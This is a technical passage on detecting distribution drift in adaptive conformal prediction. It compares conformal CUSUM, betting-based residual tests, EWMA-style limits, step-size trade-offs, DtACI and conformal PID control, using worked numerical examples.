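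The theorem that bounds the method's total coverage error sets the limit to σ = 24√log(4τ), where τ is the step at which the round began. This limit is far too high for a practical alarm. With α = 0.1, the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3 when nothing has changed, while the limit is 28 in the first round and grows. Even if every prediction set missed, the alarm could not fire before the ninth round, which starts at step 9,841, and would then fire only after about 7,500 misses in a row.

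An operator would have to set a lower limit by simulation. A limit of four standard deviations (σ = 1.2) is too low, because two misses in a row already give a ratio of 1.8/√2 = 1.27. It would detect the change in the worked example within about 17 steps on average, but would cause a false alarm about every 110 steps. The square-root scaling is accurate only for long blocks, so a usable version also needs a minimum block length. The method's theory requires independent observations.

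*Certified Adaptive Refresh* also bases its certified alarm on a fixed threshold, which is why the alarm could fire while the online method maintained its coverage.

### Conformal CUSUM

Another family of alarms uses bets on the ranks of the scores, as described in *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021). Each new score receives a conformal p-value, which is its rank among all scores so far, divided by their number, with random tie-breaking. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each step, chooses a payoff function of the next p-value that averages 1 over the uniform distribution. Under exchangeability, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm that fires when the capital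 reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever firing falsely.

The capital shrinks during a long stable period, which delays detection of a later change because the capital must first recover its losses. The conformal CUSUM therefore fires when the current capital S_n is at least c times its lowest earlier value. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, state that for independent, identically distributed data the mean time between false alarms is at least c. They also give the best payoff functions for some Gaussian changes, in the limit of a long history before the change.

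In the worked example, their payoff for a growth in scale raises the logarithm of the capital by 0.22 per step on average. A bettor who sees only whether a frozen threshold missed can gain at most 0.12, so reducing each score to a zero or a one discards almost half of the evidence. Multiplying the capital by 1,000 takes about 31 steps with the ranks and about 58 with the misses.

Ranks also have a weakness: new scores join the comparison set, so the new distribution gradually stops looking unusual and the capital stops growing. Vovk and colleagues call this decay and consider it inevitable when testing exchangeability. For binary observations, they prove that the loss stays moderate after the change for a number of steps comparable to the square root of the number of earlier observations. With 10,000 earlier observations, that is about 100 steps. An operator who misses this period may never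 get the alarm.

The choice of score also affects how fast the betting capital grows. The 2021 paper trained a random forest to predict quality ratings of white wines and then switched to red ones. Betting on the signed prediction error raised the capital to around 10⁷⁰. With the absolute error, the usual score in conformal prediction, the capital grew more slowly, and in one of three runs it visibly stalled. The alarm also responds to harmless changes in the scores, unless the p-values are weighted to account for a known kind of covariate shift.

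A detector with a guaranteed average run length can still be slow to detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, construct a case in which the delay of the conformal CUSUM grows like the square root of the average run length. Their alternative starts a new mixture of bets at every step and combines the results, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. They also point out that a detector can have a long average run length and still fire early with substantial probability, if its other runs are long enough. Their rule keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first m steps at or below m divided by the guaranteed run length. These results all assume independent observations before and after the change.

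### Betting on the gap between level and misses

The adapted level is a forecast of the miss rate, because with ideal calibration and no drift, a set with level α_t misses with probability α_t. In the worked example, the level settles at 0.0136 after the change, while the true miss rate returns to its target of 0.10. Misses are then about seven times as frequent as the level implies for as long as the change lasts. A test of err_t − α_t can therefore detect the change at any time during that period.

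The residual test below is an original derivation with no published evaluation, although its ingredients are known. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) bounds the true average miss rate using the fact that, given the past, err_t minus the true miss probability has mean zero at every step, however the data drift. The residual test replaces that unknown probability with α_t and uses betting to test whether the two differ.

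The bettor's capital after T steps is

K_T = product over t ≤ T of [1 + λ_t(err_t − α_t)],

where the stake λ_t may depend on everything before outcome t. A positive stake wins when misses are more frequent than the level implies. The capital cannot become negative if

−1/(1 − α_t) ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/α_t.

The stake is 0 when α_t ≤ 0, because the set is certain to cover, and when α_t ≥ 1, because it is certain to miss. If the miss probability is α_t at all other steps, each factor has an expected value of 1, so K_T is a test martingale and the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%.

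Adaptation drives the true miss rate back to α, so a natural stake is the one that is best if the rate is already there:

λ_t = (α − α_t)/[α_t(1 − α_t)].

A miss then multiplies the capital by α/α_t, and a covered outcome multiplies it by (1 − α)/(1 − α_t). At α_t = 0.0136 these factors are 7.35 and 0.912. With a true miss rate of 0.10, the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.117 per step on average, so a bettor who starts long after the change still reaches 1,000 in about 59 steps. One who was already betting when the scale changed needs about 110 steps, because the stakes are small until the level has moved.

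The growth rate almost equals the 0.119 available from a frozen threshold, so adaptation loses hardly any of the evidence in the misses once the level has settled. The stake also changes sign when the level is above its target. After the improvement that raises the required level to 0.273, the capital would reach 1,000 in about 75 steps.

When nothing changes, the capital slowly shrinks because the bettor bets on the level's random movements. Its logarithm falls by about γ/4 per step on average, or 12.5 after 10,000 steps, and making up that loss would delay a later alarm by roughly 107 steps. The CUSUM form avoids this by raising the capital to 1 before each bet if it is lower. The guarantee then becomes a mean time of at least c between false alarms.

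#### An allowance for the calibration set

The assumption that a level of α_t gives a miss probability of α_t fails when the calibration set is finite. If the required level happens to be 0.081 from the outset, the test statistic would reach 1,000 within several thousand steps. The discrepancy would be real, but it would come from calibration, not drift.

The remedy is to replace α_t with an upper bound u_t on the true miss probability. The factor becomes 1 + λ_t(err_t − u_t), with the stake λ_t between 0 and 1/u_t. Its average is at most 1 whenever the bound holds. If the bound holds simultaneously at all levels with probability 1 − δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c + δ. The proof of a theorem by Vovk and colleagues uses a closely related evidence process for zeros and ones with known probabilities, and u_t could replace the probability there too.

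How much this slows the test depends on the bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard limit on the distance between an empirical distribution and the true one, adds the same margin at every level. With 999 scores and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048. At the settled level of 0.0136, u_t is then 0.062, and the test needs about 640 steps to reach 1,000. A separate bound for each position in the ranked calibration scores lowers u_t to 0.034 and the number of steps to about 160, because the miss probability is less uncertain in the tail. Even with these tighter bounds, the test places no bets until the level has fallen to about 0.06, where u_t drops below the target, so it cannot detect drifts too small to push the level that low.

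### False alarms caused by dependence

These run lengths and probabilities all assume that scores are independent, or at least exchangeable, when nothing has changed, but forecast errors seldom are. Zaffran and colleagues simulated residuals in which each value was 0.99 times the previous one plus noise. The process never changed, but over 500 steps, intervals with a constant level of 0.1 covered only 72.6% of outcomes because the errors stayed large for long stretches. Intervals with adaptive levels covered 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05, but the levels had to move substantially to achieve this, even though there was no drift.

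Milder dependence can also make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose misses cluster so that their total over a long period has four times the variance it would have if they were independent. If the clusters are much shorter than 1/γ steps, the standard deviation of the level doubles to 0.03, and the average run length for a lower limit of 0.055 falls from 27,000 steps to about 1,000. The residual test also fails, because a recent miss raises the probability of the next one above α_t.

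In *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues measured how badly dependence can damage a betting alarm. They corrected the 96-step forecasts of three frozen forecasting models with an adapter, a small filter that keeps learning from the forecast errors. They also fed these errors to a conformal test martingale meant to protect the adapter. Its alarm limit allowed false alarms in at most 5% of runs.

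On five public data streams with no artificial faults, a standard version of the martingale crossed its limit in 180 of 180 runs, although the expected number under its guarantee is at most 9. Some of these crossings may reflect real changes in the streams. A controlled simulation isolated one cause of the crossings, the strong dependence between the scores of consecutive 96-step forecasts, which share 95 of their 96 target values. With targets shared as they are in practice, the martingale crossed in 58 or 59 of 60 simulated runs, even though the scores came from the true model and no learning took place. It crossed in only 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the simulation drew fresh target noise for every forecast.

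Learning was another cause of false alarms. In a simulation without drift, the scores rose while the adapter's estimate of its own noise converged, and this rise triggered the alarm. With a normal warm-up and default starting values, all eleven variants that learned the noise during operation gave an alarm in 60 of 60 runs, while eight that held the estimate fixed gave one in 1 to 3 of 60. A longer warm-up removed the alarms. On the real streams, holding the estimate fixed did not help, and the errors of the frozen models alone crossed the limit in 39 or 45 of 45 runs, depending on how they were scaled. Most of the false alarms there came from dependence that existed before any adaptation.

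An alarm that uses the scores of a model that keeps learning can also miss real changes. After an artificial, lasting change, the adapter adjusted within one forecast horizon, while the frozen model's scores stayed 14 to 17 times above their baseline for 2,000 steps. Within 960 steps of the change, a betting-based detector fired in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none of 45 on the adapter's. It did not fire in any of the 45 matching runs without the change.

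The adapter of Han and colleagues changes the forecasts, and therefore the scores. Adaptive conformal inference with a frozen model and a fixed calibration set changes only the cut-off, so it does not contaminate the ranks or the frozen-threshold misses in this way. Serial dependence and overlapping targets still affect both.

Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. This restored the guarantee in the controlled simulation with true scores. On the real streams, it greatly reduced the number of crossings, but the guarantee remains unproven there. It also slows detection. Over the whole period after the change, a detector that used every 96th score fired in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay of 405 or 501 steps depending on when outcomes arrived. It fired in 8 of 45 runs without the change over the same period. An operator with a long record from a stable period can instead replay it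 in blocks that preserve the dependence and set the limit based on the resulting false alarms.

### Drift that the operator wants to tolerate

False alarms also depend on what counts as no change. Many operators accept slow drift, such as seasonal variation or gradual wear, and want an alarm only for faults. Atarmla shows that any rule with this tolerance usually misses some faults. If a rule must keep its false-alarm probability at 5% for every drift in the scores of up to v per step, there are faults of up to 2v per step that it detects with a probability of at most 5%, however long it runs and however large the fault becomes.

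This is because a fault can look the same as an accepted drift. Suppose the scores would have drifted down at speed v, but a fault pushes them up at speed 2v. The operator sees an upward drift at speed v, which is what an accepted drift would look like without a fault. Betting tests have the same limit. This is a worst-case result, so an operator who knows that downward drift is unlikely may still detect such a fault, but that knowledge has to come from outside the scores.

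## Step size: fast repair against sensitive detection

The limits and delays calculated so far for the worked example use a step size of γ = 0.005. A larger step size restores coverage sooner after a change but also makes the level fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

When the adapted level is near the required level α*, it covers half the remaining distance in about 0.69/(cγ) steps, where γ is the step size and c is the slope of the miss rate M, so repair time is proportional to 1/γ. Without drift, the standard deviation of the adapted level is √(γα(1 − α)/2), which is proportional to √γ. After a lasting change, the excess misses add up to (α − α*)/γ on average, however long the operator waits. A tenfold larger step size therefore makes repair ten times as fast and leaves a tenth as many excess misses, but the level fluctuates about three times as much. The displacement α − α* depends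 only on the data, so its size in standard deviations shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ as the step size grows.

The table applies this to the worked example, in which the residual scale grows by half and α* is 0.0136. The alarm limit is three standard deviations below the target. (The figures for the example in this section are original calculations.)

| Step size γ | Steps to cover half the distance to α* | Total excess misses | Standard deviation without drift | Lower limit | Steps until the average path reaches the limit |
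|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 315 | 86 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 127 |
| 0.005 | 63 | 17 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | never |
| 0.05 | 6 | 2 | 0.047 | −0.042 | never |

The crossing time changes little between γ = 0.005 and γ = 0.015, then rises steeply. Above about γ = 0.018, the limit lies below α*, so the average path never reaches it. Single runs at γ = 0.02 still cross the limit, usually within a hundred steps, because the limit is only 0.0036 below α* and the level fluctuates by more than that. In these runs, the alarm depends on a chance dip as well as on the displacement.

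Above about γ = 0.025 the limit is negative, so the alarm can sound only after the level has fallen below 0, where prediction sets contain every possible outcome. At γ = 0.05 the alarm can never sound, because levels are multiples of 0.005 and a miss at the lowest positive level leads only to −0.040, which is still above the limit. An operator could raise the limit to 0, but the level falls below 0 about once every 360 steps even when nothing has changed. After the change, it falls below 0 about once every 17 steps, and about a quarter of all prediction sets contain every possible outcome.

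A limit set at a given number of standard deviations has a longer average run length at a smaller step size, because the level moves more slowly and has fewer independent chances to cross the limit in a given time. The three-standard-deviation limit has an average run length of 27,000 steps at γ = 0.005 and roughly 100,000 at γ = 0.001. Tightening the limit for γ = 0.001 to 2.5 standard deviations reduces its average run length to about 30,000 steps and its crossing time from 127 to about 105 steps.

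Published measures of repair time can hide differences between large step sizes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* measures the length of the first coverage dip after a shift, from when coverage over the last 100 outcomes falls below 89% until it returns to 89%. Each miss just after the shift counts toward that coverage figure for 100 steps, so the measure can hardly distinguish a 6-step repair from a 16-step one.

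### The level as a moving-average chart

The update rule can be rearranged, without any assumption about the data, into

α − α_{t+1} = (1 − γ)(α − α_t) + γ(err_t − α_t).

This is the formula for an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a standard control chart that gives each new value weight λ and shrinks the weights of older values by a factor of 1 − λ per step. With λ = γ, the shortfall of the adapted level is an EWMA of err_t − α_t, the same gap between misses and level that the residual test bets on. The step size chosen for adaptive conformal inference therefore also determines how quickly older values lose weight in the control chart.

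Designers of these charts choose λ according to the size of the shift they want to detect. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) gives a rule of thumb of 0.05 to 0.25 for small shifts and 0.2 to 0.4 for larger ones, but adds that there is no clear answer on how to get the most out of the chart. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compared three values of λ for a shift of half a standard deviation and found that 0.152 performed best and 0.25 relatively poorly.

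The adapted level follows the same pattern. The next table shows how many steps its average path takes to reach the three-standard-deviation limit when the residual scale is multiplied by 1.1, 1.5, or 3.

| Step size γ | Scale × 1.1 | Scale × 1.5 | Scale × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 960 | 127 | 43 |
| 0.005 | never | 66 | 20 |
| 0.01 | never | 56 | 14 |
| 0.02 | never | never | 11 |

For the smallest change, only step sizes below about 0.002 bring the average path to the limit. The lasting gap between the miss rate and the level is then 0.03, or a tenth of the standard deviation of a single error indicator. Control charts also have trouble in this range. According to *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps* (2010), the EWMA chart works better than a chart of single observations for shifts of 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations, but it still performs unsatisfactorily when shifts are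 very small.

The limits have to change with λ in the charts as well. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (2026) charts zeros and ones from several streams at once. For an average run length of about 370, its chart needed limits at 1.375 standard deviations for λ = 0.175 and 1.5 for λ = 0.35. These numbers do not transfer to adapted levels, because the chart assumes that ones and zeros are equally likely when nothing has changed.

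Long memory adds delay when the level is on the wrong side of its target at the time of a change, which the tables above leave out because they start the level exactly at its target. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) points out that lowering λ keeps shortening the delay for changes at the start of monitoring, and treats the delay for later changes as more important. By then the chart may have drifted in the wrong direction. If the adapted level is two standard deviations above its target when the scale grows by half, the average path takes 31 extra steps at γ = 0.005 and 74 at γ = 0.001.

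The adapted level also differs from a control chart in how far it can move. An ordinary EWMA of misses at a frozen threshold can rise as far as the miss rate does, but the adapted level stays above −γ, so its shortfall below α can never exceed α + γ. This ceiling is why the alarm fails at γ = 0.05, a value at the low end of what chart designers recommend.

### The step size that suits coverage

The theorem of Gibbs and Candès for a randomly switching environment leads to a different choice of γ. Write D for the average absolute movement of α* per step and L for the largest slope of M. The mean squared distance between the miss rate and its target is then at most

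L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2,

and this bound is smallest at γ = √(2D). The best step size for coverage thus depends on how much the required level moves per step, whereas the best step size for detection depends on how far it moves in the change that the operator wants to catch.

Fast repair and sensitive detection conflict little when changes are rare and more when they are frequent. Suppose α* switches back and forth between 0.1 and 0.0136. If it switches every 10,000 steps on average, the formula gives γ = 0.004, which also suits an alarm for a change of this size. If it switches every 800 steps, γ = 0.015 and the average path still reaches the three-standard-deviation limit. If it switches every 400 steps, γ = 0.021 and the average path no longer reaches the limit. A stream that changes constantly therefore needs a step size too large for the alarm to detect individual changes.

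These values are only a rough guide, since the formula minimises an upper bound rather than the error itself. With ideal calibration and no drift, the mean squared error is the variance of the level, 0.045γ, while the bound allows 0.5γ. Operators also do not know D, and Gibbs and Candès say the result is not directly applicable in practice. In their experiments, step sizes above 0.005 also protected coverage, and very small ones behaved much like a constant level.

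Interval width gives another reason to keep γ small on stable data. For Gaussian residuals and a target of α = 0.01, Zaffran and colleagues calculate that adaptation widens the average interval by 1.59% at γ = 0.03 and by 3.38% at γ = 0.05. In their simulations with residuals that depend on earlier ones, the step size that gives the shortest intervals rises and then falls as the dependence gets stronger. Strongly dependent residuals stay large or small for a long time, so a level that changes slowly works better.

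### Running several step sizes at once

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) proposed choosing the step size as the data arrive, because the best value is unknown and may change. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs several copies of the update in parallel, each with its own step size, level and error indicator. Their experiments used eight copies, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128.

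After each outcome, DtACI computes the highest level at which the prediction set would still have contained it. Each copy's loss is the distance between its level and this value, multiplied by 1 − α if its level was higher, which means its set missed the outcome, or by α if its level was lower. The method multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), then redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among the copies so that no weight falls to zero. The next prediction set uses the weighted average of the levels.

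The weights seem to offer a second alarm, because a shift towards large step sizes suggests the data are changing quickly. In a simulation, Gibbs and Candès let the mean of Gaussian data alternate between −0.075 and 0.075 in the first and last thirds of the run, and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the middle third. DtACI's average step size rose and fell with the size of the shifts. AgACI, an earlier aggregation method by Zaffran and colleagues, gives old losses about as much influence as recent ones. Its step size rose late in the middle third and did not fall in the last.

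That simulation had many large shifts in a row. A single lasting change affects the weights only until the slow copies catch up and their steadier levels give them the lower loss again. The effect can also be weak. With eight copies and α = 0.1, the formula that Gibbs and Candès recommend gives η ≈ 2.8. At that η, the average total loss of a copy with γ = 0.005 in the worked example reduces its weight about threefold relative to a hypothetical copy that moves to α* at once. The real copies move more slowly than the hypothetical one or fluctuate more, so their relative weights change less. No published test has used these weights as an alarm.

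The levels of the separate copies are more useful to an operator than their weighted average, which is harder to interpret because it can move when the weights change even if every copy's level stays the same. The fast copies restore coverage, while the copy with γ = 0.004 has almost the same trajectory as the one in the worked example and can have its own limit. DtACI already computes all eight levels, so they need no extra computation.

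Gibbs and Candès also tested whether the averaged level follows real changes in the required level. If the required level stayed constant and the averaged level only reacted to recent misses, coverage would be too high when the averaged level was low and too low when it was high. They grouped the predictions of stock volatility by averaged level and found coverage close to 90% in most groups, so on those data a low level mostly reflected a real need for wider sets. The error bars for this comparison come from resampling blocks of the data and are not guaranteed to be valid under drift.

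### Steps that shrink

Shrinking the steps over time also reduces fluctuations. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses this for the version of the update that adjusts the score threshold. On independent data from one distribution, the threshold fluctuates around its ideal value on the scale of √η_t, where η_t is the step size at time t. The threshold converges if the steps shrink suitably, but never settles if the step size is constant.

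A method with shrinking steps also repairs its threshold more slowly the longer it has been running. In their simulations, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the step sizes include t^(−0.5) and t^(−0.7). If such a stream changed at step 250,000, the threshold would need about 350 steps to cover half the distance to its new value with step size t^(−0.5), and about 4,200 with t^(−0.7). An alarm limit would have to narrow in proportion to √η_t, the square root of the step size, to stay equally strict. A schedule that enlarges the steps after a suspected shift repairs the threshold faster, but it needs an alarm to trigger the increase.

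Gui and colleagues also show why fluctuation is hard to avoid. They consider methods whose average miss rate over T steps stays within κT^(−β) of the target on every possible data sequence, for some constant κ. A larger β is a stricter guarantee, and constant steps achieve the strictest, β = 1. They compare each method with an oracle that knows the distribution and always covers with probability exactly 1 − α. On independent data, when β is above 1/2, the number of outcomes on which the method and the oracle disagree must grow at least as fast as T^β. At β = 1, they disagree on at least a constant share of outcomes, however long the method runs. This is because the oracle's excess misses vary by about √T, so a method that guarantees less variation must keep departing from the oracle's sets. Better tuning cannot remove this disagreement while the guarantee stays the same.

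Their own method uses an ordinary conformal threshold, computed from all past scores, and intervenes only when the next outcome could violate the coverage guarantee. It then outputs the whole space or the empty set. The first intervention could serve as an alarm, but it would be slow. With β = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the method allows 315 excess misses at step 10,000, which is more than ten standard deviations for independent misses. If the miss rate then rose to 27.3%, as in the worked example, the first intervention would come after about 2,100 steps, or later because the threshold slowly adjusts to the new scores.

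### Separate trackers for coverage and monitoring

The conflict arises because the same number controls the prediction sets and serves as the alarm statistic. An operator who stores the nonconformity scores can separate the two tasks by running two copies of the update, one with γ = 0.05 to produce the sets and one with γ = 0.005 in the background as the alarm. The background copy needs its own error indicators, which can be computed from the stored scores. In the worked example, coverage then recovers halfway in 6 steps, and the background level reaches its alarm limit after 66 steps.

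A frozen threshold is simpler and gives a larger signal. Its miss rate rises by 17.3 percentage points and stays there, whereas under adaptation the gap between the miss rate and the adapted level settles at 8.6 points. An EWMA of the frozen threshold's misses reaches a three-standard-deviation limit after about 60 steps with λ = 0.005 and about 37 with λ = 0.02, but the larger λ gives more false alarms. The choice of λ does not affect the prediction sets.

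The frozen threshold has to be calibrated well enough for a small rise in misses to stand out. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* sets its alarm to respond only when the miss rate exceeds a certified allowance, an upper bound calculated from the calibration data. With 100 calibration scores, a target of 0.1 and a 1.25% chance that the bound is wrong, the allowance is 0.175. The miss rate after the change in the worked example is well above that. If the residual scale grew by only a tenth, the frozen threshold's miss rate would be 0.135, which is below the allowance, so the alarm should not sound even though the data had changed.

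DriftOCP, from *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, has no step size that could hide a change from its detector. After a change, however, coverage stays wrong until the detector responds or a scheduled recalibration takes place.

Faster repair does not always require a larger γ either. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all past residuals in a window of 250 observations whenever a new outcome arrives, using a regression method that needs little computation to do this. In a simulation whose regression coefficients changed abruptly, this gave 90.5% coverage with an average interval width of 2.89, while the same regression method without the revision gave 95.5% coverage and a width of 4.13. However, the revision is a drawback for an alarm on the level, because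 the more closely the calibration residuals match the new data, the closer the required level stays to α and the less the adapted level has to move.

#### The evidence that remains in the misses

An operator who has only the deployed levels and the misses can still avoid most of the conflict by using the residual test, which does not need the level to move a certain distance.

The bettor's evidence can be measured in nats, as the average growth per outcome in the natural logarithm of the bettor's capital. In the worked example, if the bettor chooses the best stake at each level, the evidence is 0.119 nats just after the change, when the level is 0.1 and the miss rate is 27.3%. Halfway to the required level, when the level is 0.057 and the miss rate is 20.4%, it is 0.126 nats. Once the level has settled at 0.0136 and the miss rate at 10%, it is 0.117 nats. Adaptation lowers the miss rate,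 but it lowers the rate implied by the level by a larger factor, so the evidence stays almost the same.

A large step size reduces the evidence, but it weakens a limit on the level much more. At γ = 0.05, whole-space sets provide no evidence because they cannot miss, and the average falls to about 0.083 nats per outcome with the best stakes. With the simpler stake that assumes the miss rate has already returned to its target, the average is about 0.068, so multiplying the capital by 1,000 takes about 100 steps, compared with 59 at γ = 0.005.

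The allowance for a finite calibration set has the largest effect at low miscoverage levels, where a fast update often keeps the level. With 999 scores, this allowance reduces the test's evidence more than the step size does.

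## Monitoring the score threshold in conformal PID control

Adaptive conformal inference sets its cut-off indirectly, as a position in a ranked list of calibration scores. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the cut-off itself. They treat the score threshold q_t like the valve setting of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and the error indicator err_t like the plant output that the controller holds near its target. With E_t for the accumulated coverage error up to step t, the full update is

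q_{t+1} = ŝ_{t+1} + η(err_t − α) + r_t(E_t).

The middle term responds to the latest outcome, and the integrator r_t responds to the sum of all errors so far. The first term, ŝ_{t+1}, is a forecast of the next score quantile from a second model, called the scorecaster.

### Quantile tracking

Setting ŝ_{t+1} = q_t and r_t = 0 leaves the simplest version, quantile tracking:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

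A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α) and a covered outcome lowers it by ηα. Each update is a step of gradient descent on the quantile loss, a penalty whose average is smallest at the 1 − α quantile of the scores. Adding up the updates gives

q_{t+1} = q_1 + ηE_t,

so quantile tracking is also a pure integrator of past errors, although it plays the proportional part in the controller. Like the adapted level, the threshold stays displaced after a lasting change, here by η times the number of excess misses.

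The threshold has the same units as the score. If it rises from 3.8 to 5.7 degrees, the temperature intervals have become 50% wider, and an operator can see this without a calibration set.

A single update to the threshold still ignores the size of an error, as an update to the adapted level does. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Dupuy, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the zero or one in the update with a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score moves from far below the threshold to far above it. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the feedback that depends on the distance between score and threshold. This term fades at very large distances so that one anomaly cannot distort the threshold.

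This fading limits what the term adds to an alarm. With a standard sigmoid as the smoothing function, the term adds at most 0.22 to the ordinary feedback of 0.9. It reaches that maximum at a distance of about 1.5 and adds less than 0.001 at a distance of 10. A total failure of the model therefore moves the threshold barely faster than a run of near misses. The displacement also no longer counts excess misses, so an operator has to log them separately.

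### Fluctuations without drift

Let q* be the threshold that gives the target miss rate, and f the density of the scores at q*. Near q*, a threshold q misses with probability of about α − f(q − q*). The average deviation from q* therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηf per step, while the randomness of err_t adds a variance of about η²α(1 − α). In the long run the variance V of the threshold satisfies

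V = (1 − ηf)²V + η²α(1 − α),

which for small η gives

V = ηα(1 − α)/(2f).

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators*, prove that the threshold has a unique stationary distribution when scores are independent and the quantile level is rational, such as 0.9. Under the same conditions, they prove that the deviation divided by √η approaches a Gaussian distribution as η shrinks.

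The variance of the adapted level, γα(1 − α)/2, comes from the same formula with f = 1. Here f = 1 because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, adaptive conformal inference is quantile tracking applied to the rank of each score instead of the score itself. Without drift, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is known to be 1. For raw scores, the operator has to estimate f before setting any limit.

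In the worked example, f is 0.206 at the threshold of 1.645. The figures for this example are again original calculations. Suppose the operator estimates f by counting how many of 999 stored scores lie within 0.2 of the threshold. About 82 do, which gives a random error of roughly 11% in f and half that in the standard deviation of q_t. With a target of α = 0.01, the same window holds only about 12 scores, and the error in the standard deviation rises to about 15%. Calculating an exact average run length requires even more information, because the equations use the miss probability at every value the threshold can take.

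### A learning rate tied to recent scores

A fixed η suits only one scale of scores, so Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to 0.1 times the highest score in a trailing window. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its η by the difference between the highest and lowest recent scores. Both rules make the threshold noisier when the scores grow.

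With a window of 500 scores, the highest score in the worked example is typically about 3.2, so η is 0.32 and the standard deviation of the threshold is 0.26. If the residual scale triples, a new score exceeds the old maximum after three or four outcomes on average. After 50 steps, the highest score is typically about 7.4, and each miss moves the threshold more than twice as far as before. Once the window contains only new scores, η has tripled and f has fallen to a third of its old value, so the standard deviation has also tripled.

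The larger steps restore coverage faster but complicate the alarm. If the scale grows by half, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 2.467. A limit three standard deviations above the old threshold is 2.44, so on average the threshold only just reaches it. If the operator recalculates the limit with the current learning rate, the limit rises to 2.62 once the window has filled with new scores, and the settled threshold stays below it.

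A single faulty reading can cause a false alarm. Suppose one score is 32, ten times the usual maximum. The window of Angelopoulos and colleagues includes the latest score, so η jumps to 3.2 at once and the miss raises the threshold by 2.88. It takes nine covered outcomes to undo that increase, and η stays high until the reading leaves the window 500 steps later. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, the window ends one step earlier, so the update for the faulty reading uses the old learning rate, but updates for later misses use the higher one.

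A background tracker with a constant η avoids these jumps and leaves the deployed sets unchanged. A chart of E_t also does both, and it gives every miss the same weight.

### The saturating integrator

The integrator turns the accumulated error E_t into a correction that must be at least b when E_t ≥ c·h(t) and at most −b when E_t ≤ −c·h(t). Here b bounds the size of the scores, c is a constant, and h(t) is a nonnegative, nondecreasing function that grows more slowly than t. A correction of b forces the next set to cover, which keeps E_t below c·h(t) + 1. The average miss rate after T steps therefore stays within (c·h(T) + 1)/T of the target. This bound holds even for unbounded scores, for which plain quantile tracking has no such guarantee.

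Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tangent:

r_t(x) = K_I tan(x log t / (t·C_sat)).

When the argument of the tangent lies beyond ±π/2, they set the correction to plus or minus infinity, so the next set is the whole space or empty. Liu and colleagues clip the argument to keep the threshold finite. The gain K_I puts the correction on the scale of the scores, and the suggested value is a guess at their largest size. The constant C_sat sets the point of saturation. For coverage of at least 1 − α − δ by step T, the suggested value is

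C_sat = (2/π)(⌈δ log T⌉ − 1/log T),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The rounding raises the number of excess misses needed to saturate the integrator. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, δ log T is 0.46, which rounds up to 1, and C_sat is 0.57. At step 10,000, the integrator then saturates only after 968 excess misses, or 9.7% of all steps, instead of the intended 5%.

A fixed alarm limit on how close E_t is to saturation would become less sensitive the longer the system ran, because the value of E_t at which the controller saturates grows with time. With the constants above, 34 excess misses are 26% of the way to saturation at step 1,000 and 3.5% at step 10,000. The correction they produce with K_I = 4 shrinks from 1.76 to 0.22.

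The integrator also reduces the error that accumulates after a drift. Quantile tracking with η = 0.024 needs 34 excess misses to raise the threshold from 1.645 to 2.467. Adding the tangent correction to the tracked threshold reduces this to about 11 if the change comes at step 1,000 and the threshold settles soon afterwards. The correction for a given E_t then weakens as t grows, so keeping the threshold at 2.467 takes more excess misses, about 27 in total by step 10,000. The additional 16 are spread over 9,000 steps, so they raise the miss rate too little to notice.

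These figures use Liu and colleagues' version, which keeps the tracked threshold and the integrator's correction as separate terms. The original formula with ŝ_{t+1} = q_t adds the correction to the previous threshold at every step, so the corrections accumulate. An operator has to know which version is running before interpreting q_t or E_t.

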